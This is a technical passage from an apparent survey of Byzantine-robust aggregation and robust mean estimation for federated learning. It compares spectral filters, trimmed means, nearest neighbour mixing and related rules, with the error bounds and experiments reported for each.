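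The corrected threshold still assumes a variance of 1 in every direction. For other data, Anderson and Phillips estimate the trace by summing the squared distances from the sample mean and dividing by n − 1. They then rescale the vectors so that the average variance per coordinate is 1.

Corrupted vectors can inflate this estimate. A more robust estimate, from Lai and colleagues, was riskier because it was often much too low, which made the filters fail catastrophically. Anderson and Phillips kept the crude estimate and suggest removing very distant vectors before computing it. Otherwise, an attacker could use a few enormous vectors to raise the effective threshold so that the filter misses subtler corrupted ones.

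Rescaling worked well on Gaussian data with a standard deviation of 5 in every direction, although the ordinary filter sometimes did not fully match the honest average as n grew. Rescaling can fail because it fixes the average variance, while the filter tests the largest. Suppose 400 honest vectors have 768 coordinates and an effective rank of 50. After rescaling, their largest variance is 768/50, or about 15. This exceeds the corrected threshold of 8.3, so the filter would start deleting honest vectors even without an attack.

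For Gaussian vectors with unequal variances, the honest top eigenvalue is typically at most about (√‖Σ‖ + √(tr Σ/n))². In this example, this bound is 28, so a threshold somewhat above 28 would be safe. But the formula requires ‖Σ‖, which the server doesn't know.

Anderson and Phillips tested mean estimators on embeddings, the lists of numbers that neural networks use to represent words or images. They generated 400 sentences in which "field" means farmland and 400 in which it means an area of study, then took the embedding of "field" in each sentence from four language models, with 384 to 768 coordinates. Because the true mean of clean embeddings is unknown, they left out each vector in turn, estimated the mean from the rest, and measured the distance from that estimate to the vector left out. They then averaged the smallest 90% of these distances. No method clearly beat the plain mean, and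 the corrected filter did significantly worse on all four models.

They then mixed the two meanings, taking up to 45% of the 400 vectors from the "study" sentences. The corrected filter again failed badly. Quantum entropy scoring nearly matched the honest average on every model, but only with an extra rule that stopped it once it had deleted more than a fraction 2ε of the vectors. Without the rule, its errors rose significantly on both models they checked. The deletion limit therefore probably ended these runs, and the variance threshold had little effect.

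The same rule hardly helped the ordinary filter. Changing how many vectors it deleted per pass improved its results on clean embeddings but not on corrupted ones. The filter seems to have scored vectors along the wrong direction, which happens easily when variation among the uncorrupted vectors dominates the top eigenvector.

Results were similar for 1,000 pictures of cats contaminated with pictures of dogs, using embeddings of 512 to 2,048 coordinates. The ordinary filter still failed with 5,000 images and 512 coordinates, so a shortage of data does not explain the failure. On an older type of word embedding, with only 100 words, the filter did no better than the plain mean. Quantum entropy scoring was the best method on those words at 200 and 300 coordinates, but other methods beat it at 50 and 100, and it never matched the honest average.

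The corrected filter can work well on non-Gaussian data. On simulated data with heavy tails, it did better than the average of the honest vectors, which is a poor estimate for such data. Honest vectors that form separate groups are a greater risk. In another simulation, they came from three groups centred at (1, …, 1), the origin and (−1, …, −1). At d = 500, their variance is about 334 along the line through the centres and 1 in every perpendicular direction. The filter's accuracy fell as corruption increased, and Anderson and Phillips suspect that the filter was deleting an entire honest group.

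### Using a small trusted sample

A server that has some vectors it knows to be honest can set the threshold from their variance. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised filter that stops after 2εn passes, or earlier if the top eigenvalue falls below k times that of a separate clean sample. They put k between √20 (about 4.5) and 9. With ε = 0.05, even k = 9 would limit the shift to about 0.65 honest standard deviations. Their own aggregator, RandEigen, instead stops when the eigenvalue converges.

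The clean sample should be about as large as the set being filtered. At d = 500, the sample covariance of 50 honest Gaussian vectors has a top eigenvalue near 17, and that of 500 has one near 4, so a threshold taken from 50 vectors would be about four times too high for a set of 500. A clean sample that is too large sets the threshold too low, which is more dangerous.

Trusted vectors can also supply part of the mean. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant introduced this approach as semi-verified learning, in which a small clean sample accompanies a large untrusted one. Their method lists candidate means and uses the clean vectors to choose among them, so it can work even when most of the untrusted vectors are corrupt.

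*High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Zhao and Wan, 2023; later version by Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct method. Its filter runs until the p-th largest eigenvalue, rather than the largest, is below a threshold. Each pass scores vectors by how many standard deviations they lie from the mean within the p directions of largest variance, then randomly deletes vectors with high scores. When the filter stops, fewer than p directions still have a large variance. The final estimate uses the clean sample's mean in the top p directions and the mean of the remaining untrusted vectors in all the others.

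A small clean sample works well when it is used in only a few directions. If every variance is 1, the average of 50 clean vectors with 10,000 coordinates has an expected squared error of 10,000/50 = 200. Using those vectors in only 30 directions contributes 30/50 = 0.6 to that error.

Let α be the fraction of untrusted vectors that are honest, and let σ² be the largest honest variance. With at least order d/α untrusted vectors, Zhao and Wan prove an error bound of order σ/√α when the adversary only adds vectors. If the adversary also chooses which honest vectors to replace, the bound is of order σ/α and their method needs slightly more data. They also prove that no method can improve on these rates.

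They concede that their theory is weak when d far exceeds the number of participants. In one test, 500 workers, 150 of them corrupted, trained a network of about 25,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, with 50 clean images on the server. Here the theorem requires an eigenvalue threshold above 4,600σ² and allows an error above 200σ, which is more than the distance from a typical honest vector to the mean. The method still produced a more accurate network than two earlier methods that also use clean data, especially when 350 of the workers were corrupted. In the accompanying regression tests, however, corrupted workers sent only random noise, so those tests are poor evidence about attackers who coordinate.

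The clean sample must stay secret because an attacker who knows its mean can reflect half of the untrusted vectors through that mean. The server then receives two mirror-image groups at equal distances from its clean mean and can't distinguish the honest one. In training, if the server's trusted data differ from the participants' data, the clean mean will be inaccurate even without an attack.

### A filter without a variance threshold

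Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) remove the variance threshold in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*. Their Covariance-bound Agnostic Filter (CAF) needs only an upper limit f on the number of corrupted vectors.

1. Give every vector a weight of 1.
2. Compute the weighted mean, and the top eigenvalue and eigenvector of the weighted covariance matrix.
3. If this eigenvalue is the smallest so far, save the weighted mean.
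4. Reduce the weights as a soft filter does, using every vector's score.
5. If the total weight is still at least n − 2f, return to step 2. Otherwise, output the saved mean.

In the earlier example of four honest vectors and a corrupted (100, 100), with f = 1, the first pass removes (100, 100). On the second pass, CAF saves the weighted mean, (3.01, 1.01), then takes nearly all the weight from the honest vectors (5, 3) and (1, −1). The total weight drops below 3 and the run ends. Removing the honest vectors' weight does no harm here, because CAF outputs the saved mean.

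The guarantee holds for any n vectors and any choice of n − f of them as the honest ones. The squared distance from CAF's output to the honest average is at most κ‖Σ‖, where Σ is the covariance matrix of those honest vectors and

κ = 6f/(n − f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f))².

With 20 vectors and f = 2, κ is 0.84, so the error is at most 0.92 times the standard deviation of the honest vectors in the worst direction. This bound doesn't require the vectors to be Gaussian, and it holds even when n is far smaller than d.

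The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the top eigenvalue exceeded 2n(n − f)/(n − 2f)² times ‖Σ‖ (2.8 times for n = 20 and f = 2) on every pass. The usual filtering argument then shows that the corrupted vectors lose at least as much weight as the honest ones. The corrupted vectors start with a total weight of f, so each group can lose at most f, and the total weight could never fall below n − 2f. But every pass reduces at least one vector's weight to zero, so the total must fall below n − 2f within 2f + 1 passes. Therefore, the top eigenvalue must have been within the bound on at least one pass, and the variance certificate applies to the mean that CAF saved.

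Allouah and colleagues tested CAF by training a network of 431,080 parameters on images of handwritten digits and clothing, with added noise to protect privacy. They used five attackers among 15 participants for the digits and three among 13 for the clothing. When the attackers trained on false labels, CAF reached about 90% accuracy on both datasets, nearly the same as with no attackers. The best of the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median only just passed 50%. When the attackers reversed the signs of their updates, CAF reached almost 80%, still the best result.

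These results are better than the theoretical bound would suggest, since κ is 12 with five attackers among 15. The comparison includes no filter with a variance threshold, so it doesn't show what CAF loses by not having one. CAF could lose some accuracy when there is no attack, because removing extreme honest vectors often lowers the top eigenvalue, and CAF will then select a mean that leaves them out.

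The reweighting methods that Oliveira and colleagues analyse need no variance threshold either, only their cap on each vector's weight.

### Misjudging ε

Without a variance threshold, the guess at ε matters more. If a server with 20 participants runs CAF with f = 4 instead of f = 2, the error bound rises from 0.92 to 1.6 standard deviations, and at f = 6 it is 2.8. If f is below the true number of corrupted vectors, the guarantee does not apply.

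Anderson and Phillips fixed the true corruption at 20% and ran their methods with assumed rates, ε, from 1% to 46%. The corrected filter performed almost identically at every assumed rate, as did quantum entropy scoring without a limit on deletions, because the corrected threshold doesn't contain ε. Gradient descent on the weights tolerated values of ε that were too high but did worse when ε was too low, and so did quantum entropy scoring when deletions were limited to 2ε. The trimmed mean got worse on two of the four kinds of data as ε rose, since it always discards as much as its setting allows. All the data were Gaussian, so the corrected filter's insensitivity to ε may not carry over to embeddings, on which the same filter failed.

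*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) shows how to choose among several guesses of the corruption level. The server runs its estimator at each guessed level, and the method requires a known error bound for each. The server then picks the lowest level for which no two outputs at that level or above are further apart than the sum of their error bounds.

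Suppose the error bound at corruption level ε is √ε and the true corruption is 8%. The server tries levels of 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%, with error bounds of 0.63, 0.45, 0.32 and 0.22, and gets outputs of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 1.5. The outputs at 5% and 10% are 1.4 apart, more than the sum of their bounds, 0.54, so the server rejects 5%. The output at 10% is consistent with those at 20% and 40%, so the server uses 0.1.

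The error is at most three times the bound at 10%, the lowest level tried that is at least the true corruption. At 10% and every higher level, the output is within its bound of the true mean, so these outputs are consistent with one another and the server never picks a level above 10%. If it picks a lower level, that output must be consistent with the output at 10%, so it is within three times the 10% bound of the true mean. With finely spaced levels, the error limit is close to three times the one for a known ε, and the number of runs grows only logarithmically.

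The procedure needs the error bounds, which usually depend on the honest variance. Jain and colleagues prove that no method can achieve the usual error of order σ√ε when both ε and σ are unknown. The earlier list of eighteen zeros and two 90s shows why. If none are corrupt, ε = 0 and the estimate should be 9, but if the 90s are corrupt, σ = 0 and the estimate should be 0. A server therefore needs outside information about either the honest variance or the number of corrupted vectors. In an open training run, where one person may register many accounts, the number may be harder to determine.

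### What to log during a run

The server should record the top eigenvalue, the total weight removed and the number of passes, along with the threshold it used.

| Logged value | Threshold about right | Threshold too low | Threshold too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue | Falls, then settles near the honest value | Stays above the threshold, and may rise | Still well above the honest value at the end |
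| Weight removed | At most 2εn | Exceeds 2εn | Little or none |
| Passes used | Below the limit | Reaches the limit | Few or none |

A rising eigenvalue is the clearest sign of the failure at n = d = 500. With honest data, the eigenvalue starts near 4, and its expected value rises to 5.8 once the filter has deleted half of the vectors. The server should therefore also log how many vectors remain and recompute the threshold from that number.

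The limit of 2εn on the weight removed comes from the filtering argument, in which the honest vectors and the corrupted vectors each lose at most εn in total. If a soft filter removes more than this, its threshold or its ε is wrong, although a randomised filter may exceed the limit by chance. Anderson and Phillips found that their limit on deletions almost never took effect on Gaussian data. A server that reaches the limit should treat the round as suspect even if the output looks reasonable.

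A soft filter should also finish within about 2εn passes. If it stops without removing anything, there may have been no attack, or the threshold may be too high. Comparing the top eigenvalue with the value expected from honest data helps distinguish these two cases.

A filter can fail without any sign of it in the output. In Anderson and Phillips' code, the filter returns the plain mean if the deletion rule marks every vector as an outlier. This happened when they made the rule too strict, and the filter then gave no protection. The server should log such cases separately.

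It is safest to check for a threshold that is too low before any attack. The server can run the filter on vectors it generates from trusted data, using the same n and d as in training, so any weight the filter removes comes from honest vectors. The leave-one-out test on clean embeddings revealed the ordinary filter's failure in this way.

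## Choosing how to measure disagreement among honest participants

Two results on the coordinate-wise trimmed mean are both correct but differ in how the error depends on the dimension d, because they use different measures of variance. Zhu and colleagues compare the squared error with ‖Σ‖, the largest variance in any direction, and put the error at √d times the best possible. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues compare the squared error with tr Σ, the total variance, and prove a bound that doesn't contain d.

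A little algebra connects them. The trimmed mean's squared error is at most κ tr Σ, where κ depends only on f and n. The trace is the sum of d eigenvalues, none of them larger than ‖Σ‖, so

squared error ≤ κ tr Σ ≤ κd‖Σ‖.

The trace tr Σ equals r‖Σ‖, where r is the effective rank of Σ and ‖Σ‖ is its spectral norm. A rule with coefficient κ when disagreement is measured by the trace therefore has coefficient κr when it is measured by the spectral norm.

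A small example shows that the extra factor is real. Ten honest participants send vectors with ten coordinates. Each sends a 1 in a different coordinate and 0 in the other nine, and one attacker sends ten zeros. The honest average is 0.1 in every coordinate. In each coordinate the server receives one 1 and ten 0s, so the trimmed mean and the median both output 0, with a squared error of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Each coordinate has variance 0.09, so tr Σ = 0.9. The variance is 0.1 in every direction perpendicular to the diagonal and zero along the diagonal, so ‖Σ‖ = 0.1. The squared error is one ninth of the trace but equal to the spectral norm. One ninth is the smallest coefficient on the trace that any rule can guarantee when one participant in eleven is corrupt. Other rules can guarantee a coefficient on the spectral norm of less than one half. In the same example with 1,000 honest participants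 and 1,000 coordinates, they can guarantee about 0.004, while the trimmed mean's coefficient is still 1.

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, cover both measures with one definition. A rule is (f, ν, ‖·‖)-robust if its squared error is at most ν times a chosen norm of the honest covariance matrix. Choosing the trace gives the version in *Fixing by Mixing*, which they say obscures the dependence on dimension. Choosing the largest eigenvalue gives the spectral version. They put the possible improvement at √d, but that figure compares the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Compared with the trace, the squared error can improve by a factor of up to d. The honest vectors of a single round span at most n − f − 1 directions around their average, which caps the factor when n is small.

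### Coefficients under the trace measure

In symbols, a rule F is (f, κ)-robust if

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖² over i in S)

for any n vectors and any set S of n − f of them, where x̄_S is the average over S. The right-hand average is tr Σ for the vectors in S. The inequality has to hold for every S at once, because the server doesn't know which set is the honest one.

This requirement implies a lower bound on κ. Consider again the list of eighteen zeros and two 90s, with f = 2. If S consists of the eighteen zeros, its variance is zero, so the rule must output 0. If S instead contains the two 90s and sixteen of the zeros, its average is 10 and its variance is 800. The output is still 0, so the squared error is 100 and κ must be at least 100/800 = 1/8. The same calculation for general n and f gives κ ≥ f/(n − 2f).

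| Rule | Proven κ | n = 20, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f/(n − 2f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 0.84 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 5.06 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 5.06 |
| Krum | 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 6.75 |
| Lower bound for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.125 |

Krum is the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed. In the variant that Allouah and colleagues analyse, the server adds up each vector's squared distances to its n − f nearest neighbours, counting itself, and outputs the vector with the smallest total. (Gaucher and colleagues reprint the coefficients for the trimmed mean and Krum with 6f where the original has f inside the brackets. The original proofs support f.)

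The trimmed mean's coefficient is 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the lower bound. This factor is 9 if a quarter of the vectors are corrupt, and it stays bounded as long as f/n stays below one half by a fixed margin, so Allouah and colleagues call the trimmed mean order-optimal. The earlier counting argument gave a stronger limit, tr Σ × f/(n − 2f), so the trimmed mean meets the lower bound exactly.

The trimmed mean is "optimal" only in a narrow sense. The proof of the lower bound uses numbers on a line, where the trace and the spectral norm are equal. No rule can beat the trimmed mean's coefficient on such data, but the proof doesn't rule out a much smaller error when honest vectors spread in many directions.

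The other three rules fall short even in one dimension. Suppose nine honest participants send −1, nine send +1, and two attackers also send +1. The honest average is 0 and the variance is 1, but +1 has a majority, so the median, the geometric median and Krum all output 1, and their κ is at least 1. A single attacker among nineteen participants could do the same, so κ doesn't shrink towards zero as the corrupted fraction does.

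### Nearest neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues repair these rules by adding a step before aggregation, called nearest neighbour mixing. The server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, including the vector itself, and then applies its usual rule to the results.

In the example, the 18 nearest values to a −1 are the nine −1s and nine of the +1s, which average 0. The 18 nearest to a +1 are all eleven +1s and seven of the −1s, which average 0.22. After mixing, the server has nine 0s and eleven 0.22s, so the median's error falls from 1 to 0.22.

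Mixing works because a corrupted vector can enter an honest vector's neighbourhood only by being at least as close as the honest vectors it displaces. At most f vectors in a neighbourhood can be corrupt, so they can't move its average far. Allouah and colleagues prove that the mixed versions of the honest vectors have an average squared distance from the original honest average of at most 8f/(n − f) times tr Σ. A rule with coefficient κ then has a coefficient of at most

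8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1)

after mixing, which is of order f/n for all the rules in the table, again if f/n keeps its distance from one half.

The constants matter when there are few participants. At n = 20 and f = 2, the median's proven coefficient rises from 5.06 to 5.39, so the guarantee gets slightly worse. At n = 100 and f = 2, the coefficient falls from 4.17 to 0.84. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for an improvement as f/n < κ/(8 + 9κ), a threshold that is always below one ninth.

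In practice, mixing helps well beyond that. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with 17 participants, four of them corrupt, and divided the data very unevenly. They ran five attacks and recorded the best accuracy reached during training under each. Without attackers, the best accuracy was 98%.

| Rule | Worst accuracy over five attacks | With mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
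| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 75% |

The trimmed mean already has the best possible coefficient, yet it did much worse than the geometric median and improved greatly with mixing. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case analysis would explain this. The coefficient gives a guarantee for the worst data and the worst attack, and is evidently a poor guide to how rules rank on a given task. Mixing did not always help, and under one attack it lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92% to 81%.

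An older alternative, bucketing, averages the vectors in small random groups. It reduces the variance among honest vectors only on average over the random groupings, and one attacker in each group would corrupt all the averages. In the same tests, its worst accuracy was between 36% and 43% for every aggregation rule.

### The case for the spectral measure

Since ‖Σ‖ is never larger than tr Σ, a guarantee in terms of ‖Σ‖ implies one in terms of tr Σ with the same coefficient. The reverse conversion can multiply the coefficient by up to d. The spectral guarantee is therefore stronger, but whether a server needs it is an open question.

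Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, needed a spectral measure because their participants add random noise to every update to protect their data. The noise has the same variance in each coordinate, so tr Σ grows in proportion to d even if all the participants hold identical data. With a spectral guarantee, the extra error from combining attackers with privacy noise is smaller than the error from the noise alone once d exceeds f. For the coordinate-wise and geometric medians, the bound on this extra error is larger by a factor of d.

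Their rule is Smallest Maximum Eigenvalue Averaging. The server considers every set of n − f vectors, finds the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest top eigenvalue, and outputs its average. They prove that the squared error is at most κ‖Σ‖, with

κ = 4f/(n − f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f))².

For n = 20 and f = 2, this is 0.56.

The proof uses the fact that the honest set is one of the candidates, so the chosen set's top eigenvalue is at most ‖Σ‖. The two sets share at least n − 2f vectors, so dropping at most f of the n − f vectors in either set leaves the shared part. By the same argument as for the trimmed mean, this moves each set's average by at most √(‖Σ‖f/(n − 2f)). The two averages are therefore at most twice that far apart. Squaring this distance gives a coefficient of 4f/(n − 2f), or 0.5 in the example, which is slightly better than the published one.

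The amount of computation grows with the number of sets to check. There are 190 ways to leave out two of 20 vectors, 38,760 ways to leave out six of 20, and about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to leave out ten of 100. The published running time also includes a factor of d³ for computing each set's top eigenvalue. The Covariance-bound Agnostic Filter avoids the search over sets. Its coefficient is the same as the trimmed mean's in the table, but it multiplies ‖Σ‖ instead of tr Σ.

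Mixing cannot replace a spectral rule, because it chooses neighbours by their total distance. Suppose the honest vectors are Gaussian with variance 1 in each of d = 1 billion coordinates, and a tenth of all the vectors are copies of one corrupted vector slightly shorter than a typical honest one. The squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2d, and between an honest vector and a corrupted one it is slightly less, so every neighbourhood includes all the corrupted vectors. They make up a ninth of each neighbourhood and shift every mixed vector by about 0.11√d, or 3,500, in the same direction. Even a spectral filter could not undo this afterwards, since no mixed vector would stand out. An error of this size is consistent with the trace guarantee, because √(tr Σ) is about 32,000.

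### Participants whose data differ

Honest updates differ partly because each participant computes its gradient from a random batch of its examples. Bigger batches reduce this noise, and so does momentum, in which each participant sends a running average of its gradients over many rounds. Neither removes the differences caused by participants holding different data.

Let G² be an upper bound on tr Σ for the participants' full gradients that holds for all model parameters. Allouah and colleagues prove in *Fixing by Mixing* that gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule finds parameters at which the squared gradient of the average honest loss is at most 4κG², plus a term that shrinks as training continues. With κ of order f/n, the remaining error is of order (f/n)G², and no method can improve on that order for all data. As in the example of eighteen zeros and two 90s, two hospitals with unusual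 patients may send the same gradients as two attackers would. They may do so in every round, so longer training doesn't help tell them apart.

The limit is stricter when disagreement grows with the gradient itself. Gaucher and colleagues use the assumption that tr Σ is at most G² + B² times the squared gradient of the average honest loss. No algorithm can then guarantee a squared gradient below

(G²/4) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f),

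and none can guarantee anything if f/n exceeds 1/(2 + B²). With B = 0, this is the usual limit of one half. With B² = 8 it is 10%. If the loss curves 100 times more steeply in one direction than in another, B² can be as high as 198 in the worst case, which brings the limit down to 0.5%.

For bowl-shaped losses, Gaucher and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent comes within a constant factor of the best possible final error if the rule's coefficient is of order f/(n − 2f) and f/n is small enough. They treat the aggregator's output as a gradient with a bounded error and apply existing theory for such gradients, so the proof uses no other information about the attackers. With a spectral rule, the same approach gives a final error that depends on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of honest gradients at the best parameters, instead of on the total squared length of those gradients.

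They also propose a rule that repeatedly moves its estimate towards the vectors but limits the influence of distant ones. Its coefficient is 2f/(n − 3f), or 0.29 at n = 20 and f = 2. They describe this coefficient as the smallest known, but the counting argument gives a smaller one, 0.125, for the trimmed mean.

Wang and colleagues object that rules of this kind are biased, because a distant attacker still influences the result even when it is obviously corrupt. They would ignore all vectors beyond a threshold. When all the attackers pull in the same direction, their formula for the bias gives a squared error of f/(n − 2f) times tr Σ. This equals the lower bound, so the bias is no worse than the error every rule must have on some data. Ignoring distant vectors removes the error if those vectors are corrupt, but introduces one if they come from honest participants with unusual data.

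### The filter of Data and Diggavi

Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data*, were among the first to use a spectral filter when participants' data differ. They assume that every participant's full gradient lies within a distance D of the average over all participants, and that the gradient of a single random example has total variance at most σ² around its participant's full gradient. They make no assumption about where the data come from. In each round, participants send gradients averaged over b examples, and the server filters them with a method that Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant published in 2018.

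That filter needs a large set of honest vectors with limited variance in every direction. Data and Diggavi prove that one probably exists. After setting aside a further fraction ε′ of the participants, whose batches may have been unusual, the largest variance is at most

(24σ²/(bε′)) × (1 + d/((1 − ε − ε′)n)) + 16D².

The filter's error is of order √(ε + ε′) times the square root of this, and the method tolerates corruption up to ε = 1/4 − ε′.

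The ratio d/n in the bound comes mostly from the proof. With a billion parameters and 1,000 participants, it is a million, and only a batch of millions of examples would offset it. But σ² limits the total variance, so the expected trace of the noise is at most σ²/b, and the largest variance in any direction can't exceed the trace. A simpler argument, which sets aside the participants with the noisiest batches, gives a bound of order σ²/(bε′) without the ratio. The dimension can still enter through σ², which Data and Diggavi show is at most of order d log d for sub-Gaussian gradients.

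With ε = ε′ = 0.1, their probability guarantee needs about 20,000 participants in each round to keep the chance of failure over 1,000 rounds below 1%. If participants use all their data in every round, there is no sampling noise and the guarantee holds with certainty.

Even then, the final error is of order D², however few attackers there are, whereas the bound in *Fixing by Mixing* shrinks in proportion to f/n. D can also be much larger than G, because it is a maximum rather than an average. If one honest participant in 1,000 is 100 away from the average and the others are close to it, D is about 100 and G about 3. Data and Diggavi were right that the error must depend to some extent on these differences, but their bound overstates how much.

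Participants can also disagree because their datasets are small. Even if each holds s examples from the same distribution, D² can be of order d/s, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is smaller than the d²/(ns) term in the bounds for coordinate-wise rules whenever d exceeds n.

In federated learning, participants usually take several training steps before they report back. *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (Data and Diggavi, 2020) extends the method to this case. The participants' models drift apart between reports, and the bound on the final error grows in proportion to the number of local steps. Fewer local steps therefore make an attack harder to hide but require more communication.

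Changing the model can reduce error more than changing the aggregator. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, let each participant fit its own final layer and aggregate only the updates to the layers they share. They assume that one set of shared layers, with suitable final layers, can fit everyone's data. The honest updates to the shared layers then increasingly agree as training proceeds and local data increase, and the error that a single common model can't avoid disappears. The guarantee still uses the trace to measure disagreement, but that choice matters less when there is little disagreement.

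### Facts that should decide the choice

The most useful quantity to know is the effective rank of the honest updates, tr Σ/‖Σ‖. The trimmed mean's squared error is at most f/(n − 2f) times tr Σ, while Smallest Maximum Eigenvalue Averaging has a squared error of at most 4f/(n − 2f) times ‖Σ‖, so the spectral rule has the better guarantee when the effective rank exceeds 4. For the Covariance-bound Agnostic Filter, the crossover is 6.75 when n = 20 and f = 2. Below these values, a trimmed mean takes less computation and has the stronger guarantee.

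The source of the disagreement gives a good idea of the effective rank before anyone measures it. Privacy noise is equal in all directions, which favours a spectral rule. If the participants form two groups with different data, most of the variance lies along the line between the groups, and ‖Σ‖ is nearly as large as tr Σ. A spectral rule then offers little advantage, and a filter may remove the smaller group. Personal final layers, or separate models for the two groups, address the difference between the groups more directly.

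A server should measure the effective rank on updates from participants it trusts, at several stages of training. Updates from unknown participants are unsafe for this purpose because one very distant vector adds the same large amount to tr Σ and ‖Σ‖, which brings the measured effective rank close to 1. An attacker could use this to make the trimmed mean look like the right choice, then exploit its weakness in high dimensions.

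## Estimating what filtering gains when parameters far outnumber participants

The crossover points at effective ranks of 4 and 6.75 show which guarantee is stronger, but not by how much. If the honest vectors vary equally in every direction, the usual figure for filtering's advantage is a factor of √d, or 31,623 for a billion parameters. A server with 100 participants gains far less, because its sampling error would be very large even without an attacker.

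### Dividing one bound by the other

Suppose we want to estimate μ, the mean of the distribution behind the honest vectors. Ignoring constants, corruption adds at most √(ε tr Σ) to the error of a coordinate-wise trimmed mean. The best methods that can run at this scale achieve an error of √(tr Σ/n) + √(ε‖Σ‖), omitting the small confidence term in the optimal rate.

Let a be the square root of the effective rank tr Σ/‖Σ‖, and let b = √(εn), the square root of the number of corrupted vectors. Dividing both bounds by √(‖Σ‖/n) turns the first into ab and the second into a + b, so the gain from filtering is

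ab/(a + b).

This is less than the smaller of a and b, but at least half of it. The gain is therefore less than √f however large d is, where f is the number of corrupted vectors. Adding parameters can increase the coordinate-wise error, but it increases the sampling error by the same factor, and filtering can't remove sampling error.

The table gives the gain for ε = 0.1.

| Effective rank | a | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
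|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 31,623 | 3.2 | 32 | 313 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.4 | 7.6 | 9.7 |

In the top row, the number of participants sets the gain. Getting even half of the 31,623 would take a billion corrupted vectors, which means ten billion participants. In the bottom row, the effective rank soon limits the gain, so going from 10,000 participants to a million adds little.

With 1% of the vectors corrupt and equal variance in every direction, the gain would be about 8 for the phone keyboard, with 6,500 devices per round, and about 72 for the private training run, with 518,000 examples per step. For an open internet run with 17 contributors, two of them corrupt, the gain would be at most 1.4.

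The formula slightly understates the gain because it leaves out the coordinate-wise rule's own sampling error. Including that error adds a/(a + b), which is less than 1 and matters mainly when there are few attackers. With one corrupted vector and a very high effective rank, the formula gives 1, which means the attacker's effect on a coordinate-wise rule is about as large as the sampling error.

A ratio also doesn't show how large the errors are. Anderson and Phillips point out that vectors drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 have a covariance with trace about 1 in any dimension, so their average can be accurate even when d exceeds n. With n = 100 and ε = 0.1, the two bounds for such vectors are about 0.32 and 0.10. The gain is still about 3, but either error might be acceptable.

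### Gaussian tails

For Gaussian data, the corruption error of a coordinate-wise median is only of order ε√(tr Σ). If the server knows the covariance matrix or knows that all variances are equal, the best achievable error also falls, to √(tr Σ/n) + ε√‖Σ‖. The gain is again ab/(a + b), but now b = ε√n.

If the covariance is unknown to the server, a filter's corruption error goes back to √(ε‖Σ‖), while the median's stays at ε√(tr Σ). The last row of the table shows how much of the filter's gain is then lost, again with ε = 0.1.

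| Effective rank | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 1.0 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| 100, covariance unknown | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

At n = 100 the gain nearly vanishes. A figure below 1 means that the attack adds less to the median's error than sampling does, not that filtering does harm. With an effective rank of 10⁹, the attack and sampling each contribute an error of about a tenth of √(tr Σ). Because these errors are unrelated, their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares, which makes the median's total error about 1.4 times the filter's.

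The required number of participants also rises faster as ε falls. A gain of 10 takes at least 10,000 participants at ε = 0.1 and a million at ε = 0.01, compared with 1,000 and 10,000 for data with only bounded variance.

### Measuring against the honest average

If the target is the average of the honest vectors that the server received, the comparison no longer involves sampling error. Let Σ now be the covariance matrix of those vectors. The two bounds are √(ε tr Σ) and √(ε‖Σ‖), and their ratio is the square root of the effective rank.

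That effective rank can't be large when there are few participants. The deviations of the n − f honest vectors from their average add up to zero, so any one deviation follows from the others. The deviations therefore span at most n − f − 1 dimensions, which caps the ratio at √(n − f − 1), again whatever d is.

The proven constants lower this cap. When a tenth of the vectors are corrupt, the Covariance-bound Agnostic Filter's coefficient is 6.75 times the trimmed mean's, which divides the cap by 2.6.

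| n | f | Cap, ignoring constants | Cap with the filter's proven constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 95 | 37 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 949 | 365 |

Vectors from honest participants come close to the cap when they have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Gaussian vectors with equal variance in a billion directions meet both conditions.

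Filtering reduces the server's error bound by a factor of 9.4 when the target is the honest average, but by only 3.2 when the target is μ. With n = 100, f = 10 and the honest vectors scaled so that their covariance has trace 1, the coordinate-wise bound is 0.32, and the filter's bound against the honest average is √(0.1/89), or 0.034. But the honest average is about 0.1 away from μ, so most of the filter's accuracy doesn't help in estimating μ.

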